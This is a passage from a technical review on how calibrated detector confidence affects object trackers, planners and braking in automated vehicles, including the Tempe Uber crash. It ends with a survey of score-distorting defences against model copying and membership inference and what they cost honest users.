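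Probabilistic trackers store a probability that each tracked object exists and update it with each new score, as in the earlier fusion examples. Here the prior is the share of the detector's boxes that are real. If that share is 60%, a detection scored 0.7 raises a track's probability from 0.5 to 0.61, while one scored 0.5 lowers it to 0.40. An overconfident detector that reports 0.7 when it should report 0.5 therefore raises the track's probability when it should lower it, and the tracker keeps false tracks for longer.

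A frame without a matching detection also lowers the probability that the track is real. In the standard formula, if the detector finds real objects 95% of the time, each such frame cuts the odds to a twentieth of their previous value. A probability of 0.9 falls to 0.31 after one such frame and to 0.02 after two.

The position of each track usually comes from a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and weighs each measurement by its stated uncertainty. In one dimension, the filter predicts a position $x^-$ with variance $P$, receives a measurement $z$ with variance $R$, and computes

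$$\hat{x} = x^- + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z - x^-).$$

Suppose the filter predicts a box edge at pixel 100 and the detector puts it at 108, both with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The new estimate is 104. If the detector reports a standard deviation of 2 pixels when its typical error is still 4, the estimate moves to about 106, so the track follows the detector's noise more closely.

The stated uncertainty also determines which detections can join a track. A tracker set to accept 95% of correct matches would allow a gap of about 11 pixels in the first case and 9 in the second. A detection 10 pixels away would join the track in the first case, but in the second the tracker would reject it and might start another track for the same object.

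### Calibration in a driving tracker

Fabian Küppers tested both kinds of correction in his thesis, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*. He ran a Faster R-CNN detector on the Berkeley DeepDrive tracking data, which has 200 driving videos of about 200 frames each, at five frames per second. He used half of the videos to fit the corrections and the tracker's settings. The tracker dropped any track whose probability of existing fell below 0.3, and the evaluation counted only tracks above 0.5.

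The table shows results without correction, with two histogram-binning corrections of the confidence scores, and with two corrections of the position uncertainty. Tracking accuracy is 100% minus missed objects, false tracks and identity switches as a share of the real objects. An identity switch happens when the tracker confuses one object with another or starts a new track for an object it was already tracking.

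| Tracking measure | No correction | Scores, by confidence only | Scores, by confidence, position and size | Position uncertainty, each box value separately | Position uncertainty, all box values jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy (%) | 36.8 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 37.7 | 34.9 |
| Box precision (higher is better) | 82.7 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Identity score (higher is better) | 47.9 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 46.2 |
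| False tracks per frame | 3.06 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.04 | 3.18 |
| Missed objects per frame | 3.16 | 4.12 | 3.88 | 3.13 | 3.19 |
| Identity switches per object | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 2.21 | 2.38 |
| Objects tracked over 80% of the time (%) | 38.2 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 39.2 | 37.3 |
| Objects tracked under 20% of the time (%) | 18.0 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 17.9 | 18.1 |

Correcting the scores also cut the ECE of the tracks' existence probabilities from 17.4% to between 7% and 8%. The raw scores were overconfident, so the correction lowered them and fewer tracks passed the 0.5 threshold. That removed many false tracks along with some real ones.

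Tracking accuracy weights a miss and a false track equally, and 0.5 is the right action threshold when both errors are equally bad. Calibrated scores should therefore do well on this measure, and they did. For a car, however, the two errors are not equally bad. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false track, the loss per frame is 3.06 + 9 × 3.16 = 31.5 without correction and 36.3 with the best correction. At these fixed limits, the correction helps only if a miss is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false track.

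This doesn't mean such a car should use the raw scores. With calibrated scores and these costs, its limit should be 0.10, but the tracker had already dropped every track below 0.3. Küppers suggests changing the limit to recover missed objects but doesn't report testing this. Without results for other limits, we also can't tell how much of the improvement would have come from retuning the limit on the raw scores.

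One comparison suggests a benefit beyond a better limit. Adding box position and size to the correction reduced both false tracks and missed objects, whereas moving a limit normally reduces one but increases the other. The benefit appeared only with histogram binning; with the thesis's two other correction methods, the same addition changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.2 points.

Correcting the position uncertainty had a much smaller effect, and better calibration didn't always improve tracking. The joint correction brought the tracker's estimated uncertainty closest to its actual errors, reducing the average gap between expected and observed coverage from 10.7% to 7.3%, but it had the lowest tracking accuracy. The separate correction had the highest accuracy of the position corrections, although it increased the gap to 15.1%.

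Küppers thinks the joint correction made the stated uncertainty too narrow for matching, so that fewer detections joined their tracks. He left the filter's own noise setting, which describes how unpredictably objects move, unchanged, and suggests tuning it together with the correction in future work.

### Calibration and box uncertainty in pedestrian trackers

BASE, a probabilistic tracker, gives a cleaner measure of what calibration adds. It replaces each raw score with the share of training detections with that score and box width that were correct. Larsen and colleagues compared three versions of the tracker on MOT17, a collection of pedestrian videos, using the same detector for all three.

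| Use of the detector's confidence in BASE | Tracking accuracy (%) | HOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.1 | 68.2 |
| Raw score | 80.8 | 69.8 |
| Calibrated score | 81.6 | 70.2 |

HOTA is a combined measure of how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their identities. Most of the benefit came from using the raw score, which added 3.7 points of accuracy, while calibrating it added another 0.8. Part of that 0.8 may come from better ranking, since the correction depends on box width and can change the order of detections. Both the fitting and the test data came from MOT17, so the comparison doesn't show how well the correction works in new conditions.

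*UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) passes on a different kind of uncertainty. Before non-maximum suppression, a detector usually has several overlapping boxes for each object. UTrack measures how much these boxes vary in position and size and gives the variance to the Kalman filter as $R$. Other trackers of this type set $R$ by a fixed rule.

On DanceTrack, which has videos of dancers in similar clothes, this raised the HOTA of the baseline tracker, BoT-SORT, from 53.8 to 55.8. The score for keeping identities rose from 37.3 to 39.3, while tracking accuracy stayed at 89.7%. The extra calculation slowed the tracker from about 32 to 27 frames per second.

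The method did less well in crowds, and the baseline tended to beat it on MOT20, which has 62 to 246 pedestrians per frame. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues suggest that heavy overlap between people makes the measured variance inaccurate, perhaps because one group of boxes covers several pedestrians. They didn't check whether the variance matched the boxes' actual errors, so their results support passing on box uncertainty but don't isolate the effect of calibrating it.

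### A tracker for landing aircraft

The best way to use a score also depends on which errors matter most. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, studied a Boeing system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway before landing. It combines a camera detector with a tracker that estimates whether each object exists. They compared four trackers:

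- The baseline ignored the scores and counted how often detections arrived.
- The naive tracker treated each score as a true probability.
- The regression and histogram trackers used the average and variance of recent scores, and learned from earlier data what these implied.

The researchers calculated the detector's D-ECE separately for each track. Large tracking errors became more common as D-ECE rose, most sharply with the naive tracker. The two learned trackers were less sensitive to D-ECE because they, in effect, did some of the calibration.

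This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a D-ECE for one track counts justified uncertainty as miscalibration. If every detection in a track is real, its D-ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. A distant lorry with scores of 0.6 would have a D-ECE of 0.4, even if exactly 60% of all detections at that score are real. The researchers also observed the differences in calibration instead of creating them, so tracks with a high D-ECE may have been harder to follow for other reasons.

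No tracker had both the fewest misses and the fewest false positives. For every 100 real objects, the baseline had 21.7 misses and 4.8 false positives, the naive tracker 28.6 and 3.2, and the histogram tracker 20.4 and 7.9. If both errors are equally bad, the baseline has the lowest total loss, at 26.5 compared with 28.3 for the histogram tracker. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false positive, the histogram tracker is better, at 192 compared with 200 for the baseline.

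The team also made the camera images brighter or darker. The baseline's miss rate stayed below 45% over 93% of the brightness range tested, compared with 82% for the histogram tracker and 22% for the naive one. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest this may be because even a tracker that uses uncertainty can do little to recover when the detector drops real objects or reports false ones.

### What changes a planner's path

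The same team tested a driving system that forecasts where the nearest road user will go, then plans a path for the car. They ran the planner on each forecast with different uncertainty values between 0 and 1, keeping everything else the same. This is close to the experiment needed to test whether calibration affects planning, except that the uncertainty value was for a forecast and not a detection.

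The uncertainty value changed the paths of both planners tested. As uncertainty rose, the first planner kept further away from the other road user. This made it safer but worse at overall driving, which includes reaching the goal and staying in lane. The second planner gave more weight to staying in its lane. In most conditions, it did best at an uncertainty of about 0.5 and worse at either extreme.

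They then used one of two forms of the forecaster's uncertainty, the spread around the most likely path or the uncertainty about which of the alternative paths was right. In the table, zero is the cost with a perfect forecast, and lower is better. The safety cost depends only on how close the car came to other road users.

| Planner | Uncertainty it used | Overall driving cost (hundredths) | Safety cost (hundredths) |
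|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Keeps its distance | Spread around the likeliest path | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Keeps its distance | Doubt between paths | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Stays in lane | Spread around the likeliest path | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Stays in lane | Doubt between paths | −0.19 | 8.28 |

The design with the best safety cost had the worst overall driving cost, and both lane-keeping designs came much closer to other road users than the baseline. Passing uncertainty to a planner can therefore make it less safe if it responds wrongly.

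The confidence cut-off also affects the planned path. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi fed the output of six detectors to one planner on ten nuScenes scenes and measured how far each planned path was from the one the planner chose when given the true objects. The best cut-off for the average scene was 0.05 for one detector, 0.15 and 0.25 for two others, and between 0.50 and 0.55 for the remaining three. An engineer who replaces the detector but keeps the old cut-off could therefore end up far from the best setting.

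One would expect the cut-offs to differ if a score of 0.5 means something different in each detector. But the detectors also differed in which objects they found and how accurately they placed them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi then made the cut-off depend on how critical each object seemed, based on its distance and whether it was on a collision course. For a lidar detector called PointPillars, the best cut-offs were 0.52 for highly critical objects and 0.945 for all others. This reduced the average deviation from 78.3 to 40.1. The result fits the argument that an object needs a lower cut-off when missing it would do more harm. However, they chose the cut-offs using the same ten scenes on which they report results, so the improvement may be smaller on new scenes. Their measure also treats harmless and dangerous deviations alike.

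*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* shows that holding a detector to a fixed miss rate could give a planner many false alarms. With a cut-off chosen on clear days, its YOLOv8x detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the cut-off until the detector missed no more than 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. The paper proposes applying an action threshold to each box's calibrated probability instead, so that the user chooses how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The evaluation used labelled images and did not include a planner or controller.

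### Closed-loop tests

The planner studies were open-loop, meaning that the planned path never changed what the sensors recorded next. In a closed loop, a car that brakes late records the next frame from closer up, so small errors can build up. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two kinds of test can disagree. Further training raised one planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. Recalibrating a detector could likewise improve a planner's score on recorded scenes but make its driving worse.

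*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests braking in a closed loop on 155 simulated routes, with three runs each. One program steers and sets the target speed without seeing other road users, and a separate controller brakes in response to what the perception system reports. The experiment varies where in the image the detector runs. The paper's method, which probes the planner with hypothetical objects, had the fewest missed braking episodes and the fewest unnecessary hard stops of the perception systems compared. This is evidence that changing only the perception system can change braking, but the experiment didn't vary calibration. In the emergency-braking simulations by Cleaveland and colleagues, described earlier, the controller received no confidence score.

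### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s 2019 investigation report describes in unusual detail how perception output led to a failure to brake.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It therefore treated her sometimes as stationary and sometimes as moving along a traffic lane, when she was crossing the road.

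The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay emergency braking for one second because engineers worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour when the delay began, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 miles per hour, assuming no lag in the brakes.

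The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, among other factors. It did not name miscalibrated confidence as a cause. Its account of the perception failure covers object classes, predicted paths and the braking delay, but doesn't show whether the system's confidence scores were calibrated.

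Better calibration might not have prevented the crash. The system had been tracking an object for more than five seconds, so a more accurate probability that something was there would not have corrected the object's predicted path. Calibrated class probabilities could have helped if the software had considered several classes at once instead of switching between them, but that would have required a different path predictor. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed.

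### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed only the calibration of a detector's scores while a car drove, keeping the detector and controller the same. Engineers could do this in a simulator by running the same detector, tracker and controller on the same routes with raw scores, with scores corrected on held-out data, and with scores deliberately made overconfident or underconfident. Every version would have the same boxes and labels until the first score cut-off.

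Researchers would need to test the raw and corrected scores twice, once with the original thresholds and once after retuning every threshold in the detector, tracker and controller. If retuning makes the raw scores work as well as the corrected ones, the system only needed better thresholds. If a difference remains, the cause is probably something else, such as how the tracker combines scores over time or a braking threshold that changes with speed. The test should include fog and night driving as well as clear weather.

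*Check Your Blind Spots* already has suitable measures: missed braking episodes, unnecessary hard stops and preventable collisions. It excludes side and rear impacts, and collisions where the need to brake arose too late, which at 12 metres per second means less than 2.4 seconds before contact.

Detecting a change in the collision rate would take many more runs than that paper's 465 per system. If calibration cut the share of runs with a preventable collision from 2% to 1%, engineers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same routes and random seeds for every version could reduce that number. Missed braking episodes and unnecessary hard stops are likely to be more common than collisions, so a smaller experiment could measure those first.

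## Defences against model copying and membership inference

The defences in this section deliberately distort a model's scores to hinder copying or membership inference. Most of them usually leave the predicted label unchanged, so honest users who read only the label lose little, though the defences' designers usually draw that conclusion about honest users in general. Attackers can often work from the label alone too, and in several tests a sensible attacker lost almost nothing while the probabilities became much worse.

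The tests used classifiers of images, text or personal records, so every remark about a car in this section is an inference.

### Why probabilities teach a copy more than labels

An attacker who copies a model trains a new network on its answers. If the service returns probabilities $y_k$ and the copy predicts $f_k$, the usual training loss is

$$H(y, f) = -\sum_k y_k \log f_k,$$

which is smallest when the copy's probabilities equal the service's. If the service returns only "pedestrian" for the earlier example, the copy's targets are 1, 0 and 0. If it returns 0.84 for "pedestrian", 0.11 for "cyclist" and 0.04 for "background", the copy also learns that this object looks more like a cyclist than like empty road. The logarithm of 0.84/0.11 even gives away the margin between the top two logits, which is 2.

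Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) measured how much a model's output probabilities help an attacker copy it, compared with labels alone, in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, a copy trained on probabilities needed 4,800 queries to give the same label as the original on 78% of test images. A copy trained on labels needed 19,200. On handwritten digits, a copy trained on 300 images with probabilities did slightly better than one trained on 19,200 with labels.

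Copying a model from its probabilities can lose its advantage over copying from labels if the original model is very confident. In *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a copy of a CIFAR-100 model reached 47.3% accuracy from probabilities and 47.0% from labels, a difference within the noise. The original's median top probability was 0.994, so the probabilities added little information to the label. Softening the probabilities with a temperature of 2 raised the copy's accuracy by 0.9 points, and a temperature of 4 raised it by 4.7 points.

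Temperature scaling softens an overconfident model's outputs in the same way, so it can help a copier. A temperature of 4 is too high for calibration, though, because it lowered the median confidence to 0.42 for a model that is right 71% of the time. The copier's gain at a temperature of 2 is probably closer to what it would get from a well-chosen correction. On CIFAR-10, softening didn't help the copier at all.

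### Six ways to change the answer

The simplest defence is truncation, which returns only the highest probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, note that two commercial language-model services returned only 2% and 0.03% of the available values. Truncation keeps the label and doesn't alter the scores that remain. But a service that returns only the top class can hide the pedestrian score that a braking controller needs.

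Rounding the scores also keeps the label, unless it creates a tie. It seems to do little against membership inference. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) tested an attack on a model trained on people's location records. The attack was right 73.0% of the time with unrounded scores and 72.9% with scores rounded to one decimal place.

Lee and colleagues' own defence, Reverse Sigmoid, adds deceptive noise. It replaces each probability $y_k$ with

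$$\hat{y}_k = a\Bigl(y_k - \beta\bigl[\sigma(\gamma\,\sigma^{-1}(y_k)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\beta$ sets the size of the distortion, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $a$ makes the results add up to 1. High probabilities go down and low ones go up. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the pedestrian's 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 become 0.53, 0.23 and 0.24. The label is still "pedestrian", but a controller with a limit of 0.75 would no longer brake.

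"Background" now also scores higher than "cyclist", because the formula can turn two different probabilities into the same output. This makes the distortion hard for an attacker to reverse, but it also means engineers can't fully compensate by retuning a threshold, which works only if the output always rises with the original probability.

Reverse Sigmoid is designed to keep the model's predicted label, and it did so for at least 99% of inputs on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10 it changed 15% of the labels, although accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Many of those labels were presumably wrong already, so most of the changes don't show up in the accuracy figure. On the same dataset, the defence reduced agreement between the original model and a copy trained on its probabilities from 82% to 40%. An attacker who ignored the probabilities and trained on labels still reached 78% agreement,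 so the defence slowed copying but did not prevent it.

Prediction poisoning, by Orekondy and colleagues, doesn't try to keep every label. As Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, describe it, the service returns the weighted average

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,\eta.$$

The defence chooses the poison $\eta$ to turn the copy's training updates as far as possible from their correct direction. If $\eta$ assigns all the probability to "background", the pedestrian's label flips once the poison's weight $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.45. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests on two datasets, copies were still close to 50% accurate even when the poison had reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero, because the poisoned outputs still resembled the true ones too closely.

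Kariyappa and Qureshi's alternative, adaptive misinformation, gives wrong answers only to queries that look unusual. An attacker without suitable images has to send unrelated ones, and the model's highest probability for these tends to be low. When that probability falls below a limit, a second network, trained to be wrong, answers instead. On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, this defence held the attacker's copy of the model to 14.3% accuracy. Prediction poisoning held it to 63.6% when the defended model was about equally accurate, at 91%. Kariyappa and Qureshi measure harm as lost accuracy on ordinary test images, and report that the loss can stay below 0.5%.

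I think this defence would be the most dangerous of the six in a car. A pedestrian in fog also gets a low score, and the defence would replace an uncertain but useful answer with a wrong one. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the two networks' confidence until it looks the same, so that an attacker can't tell which network answered, but then a controller couldn't tell either.

Gradient redirection, by Mazeika and colleagues, limits how far each answer can move. It picks new probabilities $\tilde{y}$ that push the copy's training in a harmful direction, subject to

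$$\sum_k |\tilde{y}_k - y_k| \le \epsilon.$$

The sum is called the L1 distance, and for probabilities it lies between 0 and 2. The method raises the probability of the most misleading class by at most $\epsilon/2$ and lowers those of the least misleading classes by the same total. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the pedestrian's probabilities might become 0.71, 0 and 0.29. With $\epsilon = 1$, they might become 0.46, 0 and 0.54, which flips the label to "background". A flip is impossible only if the top class leads by more than $\epsilon$.

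For a controller, this limit could be more useful than a guarantee about the label. No class's score can move by more than $\epsilon/2$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a reported 0.12 means the original score was between 0.07 and 0.17. However, small distortions gave little protection. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on well-chosen images had an error rate of 9.0% without the defence, 9.5% at an average L1 distance of 0.1, and 15.5% at 0.5. A limit of 0.5 lets a score move by up to 0.25, which is far too much near an action threshold of 0.10.

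### ADS-C

ADS-C, a 2026 defence by Ullah and Khojasteh, distorts each answer as much as it can without changing the label.

1. The defender trains a small network as a stand-in for the copy, then makes two shifted versions of it. One matches the defended model slightly better and the other slightly worse.
2. For each query, the software compares the log-probabilities from the two versions. A class that the worse version favours gets a positive value $\Delta_k$, because teaching it to a copy should do harm.
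3. The software adds $\lambda\Delta_k$ to the log-probability of each class and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It lowers $\lambda$ for this input if the requested strength would bring any other class too close to the top one.

For top class $t$ and logits $z$, let $c_k = \Delta_k - \Delta_t$ be the rate at which class $k$ catches up. The largest permitted strength is

$$\lambda(x) = \min_{k:\,c_k > 0} \frac{(z_t - z_k) - m}{c_k},$$

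with a floor of zero and the requested $\lambda$ as a ceiling. The constant $m$ is the lead that the top class must keep, which Ullah and Khojasteh set to 0.05.

Suppose the logit for "cyclist" catches up with the logit for "pedestrian" at a rate of 2, and the logit for "background" does so at a rate of 10. They start 2 and 3 below the top logit, so the limits are 1.95/2 = 0.98 and 2.95/10 = 0.295. The software uses the smaller limit, 0.295. The probability of "pedestrian" then falls from 0.84 to 0.46, "cyclist" stays at 0.11, and "background" rises tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.43. The label is still "pedestrian".

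Without the fourth step, the method reduced the defended model's accuracy more than the copy's. At one setting on CIFAR-100, the model lost 12.2 points and the copy lost 5.9. With the fourth step, the model's accuracy didn't change in any of 360 test configurations. The table shows the copies' accuracy at the strongest setting. Tiny-ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Copy's accuracy in Ullah and Khojasteh's tests (%) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
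|---|---|---|---|
| From undefended probabilities | 47.3 | 81.4 | 47.8 |
| From defended probabilities | 30.0 | 51.8 | 34.5 |
| From labels alone | 47.0 | 81.6 | not reported |

On CIFAR-100, the copy lost 17.4 points if the attacker kept using the probabilities, but only 0.3 points if the attacker switched to the labels. Ullah and Khojasteh correctly say that the defence reverses the incentive to copy from probabilities, but returning only the labels would have protected these two CIFAR models just as well.

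A defender has to return some wrong labels to make a label-only copy less accurate. When Ullah and Khojasteh skipped the fourth step for a tenth of the CIFAR-100 inputs, the copy's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, and the defended model's accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

They measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the reported ones $\hat{p}$:

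$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{\hat{p}_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the reported probabilities equal the original ones and grows as they move away. At the setting Ullah and Khojasteh recommend, it averages 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100. If the original model was certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.85 means a reported score of $e^{-0.85}$, or 0.43. They acknowledge that this is a drawback for applications that use the whole distribution, such as risk calibration, but argue that it affects attackers almost exclusively because honest users read the label.

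The CIFAR-10 results also imply a minimum calibration error. At the strongest setting, the version of the defence without the fourth step lowered the model's accuracy by 77.6 points, so the fourth step must act on at least 77.6% of images. On each of these, another class scores almost as high as the top one, so the top score can't exceed 0.51. Even if the top score were 1 on all the remaining images, the average confidence would be at most 0.62. The model is right 92.7% of the time, so its ECE must be at least 30%. Without the defence, its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 7.3 points.

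### Caliber

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves most users' scores unchanged and distorts only those sent to accounts that monitoring software has flagged as suspicious. For those accounts, it adds to each logit a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

The noise can change the label. With $\sigma = 1$, "cyclist" scores higher than "pedestrian" in about 8% of queries. The wrong label can also have a high score. If the noise is −2 for "pedestrian", +2 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background", the answer changes from "pedestrian" at 0.84 to "cyclist" at 0.84.

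In this paper, "calibration" means choosing the noise level that lowers the model's accuracy to a target, which has nothing to do with making confidence match frequency. The same noise affects models differently because their logits have different scales. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the variance by the square of the model's median margin $S$, which gives $v = \sigma^2/S^2$, and fit the curve

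$$\tilde{A}(v) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + (v/v_{50})^{q}}.$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for the undefended model, and $c$, $v_{50}$ and $q$ are fitted constants. Solving the curve for $v$ gives the noise needed for any target accuracy. Across 25 combinations of image model and dataset, measured accuracy missed the target by 1.1% on average.

A copy trained on noisy answers picks up much of their error. In one test, the noise lowered a CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. Three copies reached between 49.3% and 51.5%, compared with about 60% without the defence. They were more accurate than the answers they learned from because training on many noisy answers averages out some of the noise. In a similar test with language models, two of three copies were slightly worse after training on the answers than before.

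An attacker can remove more of the noise by repeating queries. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging $M$ answers reduces its variance to $\sigma^2/M$. With 16 answers per image, a copy reached 60.4%, compared with 60.5% without the defence. When Caliber instead reused the same noise for the same image, repetition didn't help and the copy stayed at 50.3%. Wang and colleagues note that near-duplicate images would still produce fresh noise. Exact repetition doesn't help against ADS-C either, because it always gives the same answer to the same input.

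Caliber acts only on flagged accounts, so it affects ordinary users only if the monitoring software flags them by mistake. Such mistakes are plausible because heavy legitimate use can look like copying. A fleet of cars that sends its images to a remote model, for example, might well look suspicious. Wang and colleagues write that a wrongly flagged user who needs the full scores is affected at much milder settings than one who reads only labels, and that providers should keep this kind of degradation out of safety-critical deployments.

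### MemGuard and HAMP

MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, is applied after training and hides the differences between a model's confidence scores for training examples and those for new ones.

The defender trains a classifier to carry out membership inference. For each query, the software searches for the smallest change to the scores that keeps the predicted label and makes this classifier's output equal for members and non-members. It then applies the change with a probability that keeps the expected L1 distance within a budget. If the necessary change has a distance of 0.8 and the budget is 0.4, the software applies it with probability 0.5. The choice is fixed for each input, so repeated queries don't reveal the original scores.

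On the location records, changing the scores by a distance of about 0.8 reduced every tested attack to guessing. Without the defence, the best attack was right 81.1% of the time. Jia and colleagues guarantee that no label changes, because changing even 1% of labels might be unacceptable in finance or healthcare. They also limit how much the scores can change, because users want the scores.

That budget is still a problem for a controller because it is an average. Some answers are unchanged and others move by more than the budget, and a user can't tell which is which. At a distance of 0.8, the probability of one class can rise or fall by 0.4. The distortion also affects new images, which are the only kind a car's detector receives on the road.

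HAMP, as described in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025), trains the model on softened labels and penalises overconfident predictions. When the model is in use, HAMP also replaces each output with a low-confidence distribution that keeps the predicted label. A nearly certain detection and a doubtful one would then look much alike to a controller.

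Forough and Haddadi criticise this uniform treatment. Their defence, DynaNoise, adds noise to the logits according to how spread out the model's probabilities are, then smooths the result with a temperature. They report that it substantially lowers the success of score-based attacks while keeping accuracy competitive on two image datasets and one text dataset. They assume that attackers rarely repeat a query, and the defence doesn't cover attacks that use only labels.

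### Do calibration and privacy conflict?

*To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* tested calibration and defence on the same network, a dog-breed classifier. An overconfident network gives scores near 1 to many new images as well as to its training images, so the two are hard to tell apart. The new images that one attack wrongly classified as training images had an average top score above 0.99, while those it correctly classified as new averaged 0.76.

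The experiment compared two calibration methods with two defences. Label smoothing trains the network on slightly softened labels, and a Laplace approximation accounts for uncertainty in the final layer's weights. The defences were a temperature of 10 and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. In the table, attack success is the chance that an attack ranks a random training image above a random new one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

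| Network | Test accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Attack success, top score (%) | Attack success, top three scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7 | 25.1 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Label smoothing | 64.7 | 5.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6 | 5.6 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Temperature of 10 | 59.7 | 51.0 | 69.8 | 79.6 |
| L2 regularisation | 48.2 | 11.9 | 61.8 | 61.9 |

Label smoothing lowered the ECE by 19 points and made the attacks more successful, which fits the paper's conclusion that there is a trade-off between calibration and defence. The high temperature raised the ECE and weakened the attack on the top score, but it didn't weaken the attack on the top three.

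The other two rows don't fit this pattern. The Laplace approximation removed most of the calibration error but left the attacks about as successful as before. L2 regularisation lowered both calibration error and attack success, but it also reduced accuracy by 11.5 points. These figures all come from a single training run, on a network that classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 60% of new ones. The attacks would probably succeed less often against a network that generalises better.

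I think calibration conflicts with these defences mainly when it changes the network itself. Label smoothing retrains the network, and the new network's outputs may differ more between training images and other images. Temperature scaling only recomputes the existing scores, which an attacker with the full probabilities could also do, so it can't add information about the original training images. It might help a simple attack that looks only at the top score, but not one that makes the best use of all the scores. The same is true of isotonic regression on a detector's scores, except that it may reveal a little about the images used to fit it.

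A carmaker that corrects confidence scores after training therefore has less reason to worry about privacy than the paper's conclusion suggests. But it can't have both strong distortion and calibrated probabilities, because the distortion has to be applied after the correction.

### What labels still reveal

Labels also reveal information about membership, which a defence that leaves them unchanged can't hide. The model trained on location records labelled all of its training examples correctly but only 60.3% of new ones, so a correct label is evidence that an example was in the training data.

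Someone who knows the true labels can infer membership from whether the model's prediction is correct. If half of the examples come from the training data, Jia and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that this method would be right in about 70% of cases for location records, 74% for hospital records and 64% for tissue images. Without any defence, the neural-network attack on the scores was right in 73%, 69% and 63% of cases, respectively. MemGuard can reduce that attack to guessing, but it can't make the method based on labels less accurate.

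The remedy for membership inference is to train a model that does almost as well on new examples as on its training examples. This would also benefit a car that relies on the model, and it doesn't require distorting the confidence scores.

### How designers measure harm to honest users

The table shows how the designers of these defences measure what honest users lose.

| Defence | Can the label change? | Measure of harm |
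|---|---|---|
| Reverse Sigmoid | Yes, though it aims to keep it | Accuracy, agreement with the original labels, and three measures of distance from the original scores, including KL divergence |
| Prediction poisoning | Yes | Accuracy and L1 distance |
| Adaptive misinformation | Yes, for unusual inputs | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Gradient redirection | Yes | Accuracy and L1 distance |
| ADS-C | No | Accuracy and KL divergence |
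| Caliber | Yes, for flagged accounts | Accuracy and agreement with the original labels |
| MemGuard | No | Share of labels changed and L1 distance |

None of these measures compares a score with how often the prediction is right. L1 distance and KL divergence compare the new scores with the old ones, so they can't distinguish a change that worsens calibration from one that improves it. Temperature scaling that corrects the pedestrian's score from 0.84 to 0.63 changes the scores by an L1 distance of 0.43, which is more distortion than MemGuard needs to defend against one of the attacks on tissue images.

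Top-1 accuracy, the share of inputs for which the highest-scoring class is correct, is an even worse guide. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a defender can game it by raising the temperature, which preserves accuracy but destroys information. They therefore exclude results with an L1 distance above 1.

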